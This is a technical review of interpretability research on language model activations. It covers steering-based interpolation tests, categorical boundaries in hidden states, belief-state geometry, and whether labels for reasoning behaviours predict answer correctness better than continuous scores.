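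*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) shows why results need to be compared with those from rival groups. Levinson grouped related dictionary directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B and also made random groups of the same sizes. Three random groups passed his initial checks. He then steered the model towards a target within each group and had another model judge whether the text it produced matched the target's description. The eight real groups that qualified for this test scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the random ones scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one real group scored higher than the best random group. Levinson therefore doesn't treat a steering score as confirmation on its own.

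### Moving an activation in small steps

Most steering experiments compare a model with and without a push. A graded test moves the activation in small steps from the centre of one cluster, $c_A$, to the centre of another, $c_B$:

$$h(\alpha) = c_A + \alpha\,(c_B - c_A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

At each step, the researcher records how the model behaves. An abrupt change in behavior may not mark a border between states, because the way models produce probabilities can make a steady change look abrupt.

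A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. If only two tokens are possible and the second's logit exceeds the first's by $d$, the probability of the second is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$. Suppose $d$ rises linearly from −4 to 4 as the activation moves.

| Distance moved | Logit difference | Probability of the second token |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | 0.02 |
| 25% | −2 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
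| 75% | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.98 |

Nearly four fifths of the change in probability happens in the middle half of the path. If the logit difference ran from −20 to 20 instead, the rise from 0.12 to 0.88 would take up only the middle tenth, and the plotted probability would appear to jump. The logit difference would still have no step, so researchers should plot the logits as well as the probabilities.

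Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern in a real model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one, while steering it towards or away from that persona. They modelled the persona's log-odds, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence, as a sum:

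$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')} .$$

Here $c$ is the persona, $c'$ is its absence and $x$ is the set of examples. Steering shifts the first term on the right, and further examples add to the second. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with behaviour at held-out steering strengths. A small change in steering strength or the number of examples could change behaviour suddenly near the point where the two outcomes were equally likely, although the log-odds changed smoothly.

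#### Steps that also appear in the logits

A step in the logits themselves is harder to explain away. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of sentences that differed only in the last word and moved the activation from one to the other, recording the output at 50 points. For "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The logit difference followed a similar path. For more similar pairs, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the change was close to linear.

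The jumps were absent from untrained models and grew sharper with training and model size. This pattern is much better evidence of a boundary than a jump in probability alone. But the researchers changed activations after the first layer, where the last word probably still dominates, so the boundaries may separate words rather than types of reasoning. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

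Jumps may partly reflect a general resistance to disturbance. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", where small changes to an ordinary activation have little effect on later layers. If every ordinary activation has a plateau around it, moving between two members of the same cluster could also produce a jump.

The shape of the response also depends on what researchers vary. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), increasing a scaling factor worked almost like an on/off switch, while steering more layers changed the model smoothly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns across five traits in a single model. Autonomy and deference rose steadily until the output collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse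 at medium strengths and then jumped to a new stable behaviour. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed the model's usual behaviour.

#### A graded test for reasoning states

A graded test of "deduction" and "checking" could work as follows:

1. Choose real deduction steps from many problems, and add $\alpha(c_B - c_A)$ to their activations in 20 equal steps. Starting from real activations matters because a cluster's centre may not resemble any activation that the model actually produces.
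2. At each step, record the logits and generate 100 continuations. Raters who do not know $\alpha$ then judge how much checking each continuation contains.
3. Repeat the test with pairs of steps from the same cluster and with random directions of the same length.
4. Compare the shape of the response for different starting points, layers and problems.

If the model's response repeatedly jumped at the same place between clusters, but did not jump within them, that would be good evidence of a threshold. The path between clusters also needs checking, because *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that beliefs in numerical tasks can lie along curved surfaces. A straight line between two points on a curve passes through activations that the model does not normally produce.

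Even if interpolation revealed a clear threshold, the activations themselves might not form separate groups. Later layers could respond abruptly to a signal that varies smoothly, just as a thermostat turns on the heating at 18°C although room temperature changes gradually. Interpolation creates in-between activations and tests their effects, but researchers have to look at ordinary reasoning traces to find out whether such activations are rare there.

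### A suspected boundary and several controls

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* has a sharper design because the researcher, Jon-Paul Cacioli, specified the boundaries before collecting data. Categorical perception is the tendency to notice a difference more easily when it crosses a category boundary. In speech, for example, people distinguish two sounds more easily if they hear one as "b" and the other as "p". Cacioli asked whether language models represent 9 and 10 as further apart than their values imply, because 9 has one digit and 10 has two.

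He placed numbers in short sentences, recorded activations in six models, and measured the distance between each pair of numbers. He then compared two explanations of these distances. The first uses only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second adds a fixed amount if the pair crosses the boundary:

$$d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j| + \lambda\, B_{ij} ,$$

where $B_{ij}$ is 1 for pairs that cross the boundary and 0 for the rest. Cacioli set $\lambda$ to 1 in advance, so the second explanation could not win merely by having an extra number to adjust. The table shows how much the boundary term improved the rank correlation with the real distances.

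| Items | Suspected boundary | Change in correlation across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 4 to 20 | 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| Numbers from 70 to 130 | 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| Numbers from 11 to 19 | 15 (control) | Negative in all six |
| Numbers from 130 to 170 | 150 (control) | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| Temperatures from −20 to 100°C | Between cold and hot, at about 22°C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
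| Made-up words in a stated order | An arbitrary position | +0.004 to +0.017 |

The evidence for a boundary is strong at 100 but less clear at 10. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the improvement was 0.023 at 10 and 0.017 at the control position of 150. Four of the planned hypotheses could not be tested, mainly because the stronger models almost never made a mistake when asked which of two numbers was larger.

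The temperature control is the most relevant to reasoning states. "Hot" and "cold" differ in meaning, but 21°C and 23°C are written in the same form, and the models showed no boundary between them. Cacioli concludes that a change in written form is enough to create a boundary. He adds that hot and cold have no sharp dividing line in ordinary language, so a sharper distinction in meaning might still create a boundary. A boundary around backtracking could likewise come from wording, such as the word "wait".

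Cacioli also pushed the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, the strongest push changed the model's confidence in its comparisons by 0.621 logits, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where the boundary was clearer in the activations, the change was only 0.018. The layer with the clearest clusters may therefore be a poor place to test their effects. He tested only four push strengths, too few to show whether the effect changes abruptly or gradually as the push gets stronger.

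Researchers could adapt this design to reasoning by inserting errors of different sizes into a calculation. If the correct result is 84, they could replace it with 85, 90, 100 or 150 and measure how the activations change. They would predict a boundary at the error size at which the model usually starts to backtrack, and test control boundaries at other sizes. Recording the activations before the model writes "wait" would reduce the influence of that word.

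### Discrete causes can produce continuous activations

Research on belief states shows that activations can form a continuum even when the states are separate, because a model may represent how likely each state is instead of which state is present. So a continuum, which has so far counted against separate states, doesn't rule them out.

This research uses hidden Markov models, in which a process is always in one of a few hidden states, emits a symbol at each step and then may move to another state. For example, a process could emit 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeat. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 can't be sure whether it was the fixed 1 or a random one. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so her belief should be two thirds to one third. If the next digit is also 1, she knows that the first 1 was the fixed one, because a random digit is always followed by 0.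 (This example comes from a post by Adam Shai about the work below.)

In general, if $b$ is a row of probabilities for the hidden states, an observer who sees symbol $x$ should update it to

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The denominator is a single number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty, and the centre represents complete uncertainty.

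In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained a small network on symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all the observer's possible beliefs form a fractal. They used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the network's activations and recovered the same fractal. Although the process had three states, the activations represented many points between the corners.

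The number of clusters can differ from the number of causes, as an example with two coins shows. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. After one more head than tails, the probability that it is the 60% coin is 0.60. After two, three and four more, it is 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84. These beliefs form a fairly smooth scale, although there are only two coins. If the coins landed heads 99% and 1% of the time, each flip would be much stronger evidence, and most beliefs would lie close to 0 or 1 after a single flip.

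Conversely, a continuous cause can produce separate groups of activations. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. After one flip, the best estimate of that chance is two thirds if the coin landed heads and one third if it landed tails. A model that represented this estimate would have two separate groups of activations.

#### From toy networks to language models

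Later work has extended the 2024 result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, can build the geometry of beliefs. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. They found similar geometry, although the models had not been trained on these processes. A linear probe could recover the ideal beliefs from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs, R² was extremely low.

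Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones representing a different belief. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the model's predictions close to those the new belief implied, and random beliefs did not have this effect. The new belief could be anywhere in a continuous space, so the result confirms that steering can work without separate clusters. They caution that part of the effect may come from information about the next letter alone, and that they chose processes with low randomness.

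*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea steered a model as it wrote, using eight directions arranged in a ring and moving to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. He then trained a smaller model on the resulting 400,000 documents. Even an ideal observer who knew the whole procedure could identify the current direction only 76.2% of the time. A probe on the smaller model's activations identified it 57.7% of the time.

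Jerpelea's work also shows how cluster centres could mislead. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the correct order. But the smaller model's activations just after a change might still have reflected the previous state, which was always a neighbour, and this alone could have pulled the averages into a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A more targeted search still found a ring that explained 38% of the variation between the averages, and the true order fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders. Average activations could mislead researchers who map reasoning states in the same way, because checking often follows calculation and its activations might still reflect that earlier state.

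It is less certain whether ordinary text produces this geometry. Levinson tested 13 groups of directions that seemed to form triangles or similar shapes. If a group represents a mixture of states, a token's position within the shape should predict the next token better than any single direction does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two samples, and none of the three random groups did. He calls the evidence preliminary.

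A reasoning model might track whether an earlier step contains an error. The step either contains one or doesn't, but the model's activations could vary smoothly from confidence to doubt. A taxometric test might then indicate a continuum in the activations, even though the problem has two categories. Researchers who claim to have found discrete states therefore need to say whether those states are in the problem, in the process that produced the training text, or in the model's activations.

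### Do state labels predict better than scores?

A natural kind should support predictions about data that weren't used to define it. For reasoning states, an obvious outcome to predict is whether the model's final answer is correct.

In August 2026, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, published a large study of this question. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also accept images. GPT-4o marked nine behaviours as present or absent in each trace. The researchers then calculated what they call behavioural lift:

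$$\mathrm{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent}) .$$

Training for reasoning made self-correction, hypothesis testing and acknowledging uncertainty much more common. For example, self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of traces from reasoning models and 3% to 15% from comparison models. But these three behaviours had the lowest lift of the nine.

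Question difficulty could explain part of this, because models may express more doubt on hard questions. To check, the researchers generated eight traces for each of 250 math problems and compared traces of the same problem. They used two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The table gives the differences in accuracy in percentage points.

| Behaviour | All text models | Same problem, reasoning version | Same problem, ordinary version |
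|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Self-correction has some predictive value, but how much depends on the model. Its lift is more than three times as high in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B as in the ordinary one. In the reasoning version, acknowledging uncertainty predicts almost nothing about whether the answer is right, even if an analyst can reliably identify "uncertainty" as a state in the traces.

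The result for well-matched confidence is less convincing than its size suggests, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces. A judge that knows an answer is wrong may be more likely to call a confident trace overconfident, which would build correctness into the label. Among text models, traces labelled as having well-matched confidence were correct 99.6% of the time. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o gave this label to only 3.4% of the text traces that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, compared with 95.9% of sound traces. But GPT-4o also classified which traces were sound. Repeating the labelling without the correct answer would show how much access to it affected the labels.

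Nyandwi and colleagues say that lift does not measure causes. They also used only yes-or-no labels, so a trace with one small correction counts the same as a trace with ten large ones.

#### What classes cost

Replacing a score with classes loses information, as it does in psychiatric diagnosis. The loss depends on the number of classes and where the cuts fall. Suppose a bell-shaped "checking" score correlates at 0.5 with a later outcome, and the outcome rises steadily with the score. If an analyst replaces each score with the average of its class, the correlation falls as follows.

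| Classes | Variation in the score that remains | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original score) | 100% | 0.50 |
| Five, with the best possible cuts | 92% | 0.48 |
| Three, with the best possible cuts | 81% | 0.45 |
| Two, cut in the middle | 64% | 0.40 |
| Two, with the top 10% in one class | 34% | 0.29 |

A yes-or-no label for a rare state can therefore lose a lot of information, while five well-placed classes lose very little. Even if five reasoning states were only a continuum cut into five pieces, we would expect them to predict correctness almost as well as a continuous score. Finding that they do is no evidence that the states are real categories, although it may be a good reason to use them if they are easier to understand.

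A label would be more informative evidence if it improved predictions that already account for the score. If crossing a boundary changes what the model does, two steps with almost the same score but different labels should have clearly different outcomes. The label should add nothing if checking is only a matter of degree. The analyst should let the score's effect follow a curve rather than a straight line, because otherwise a label can look useful just by capturing a bend in that effect.

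Nyandwi and colleagues already have much of what this comparison needs. Their linear probes, trained on the activations of Qwen3-4B, detected several of the behaviours better than chance, and the probes' raw outputs could serve as continuous scores. Researchers could then predict correctness from the labels, the scores and both together, fitting the predictors on some problems and models and testing them on others.
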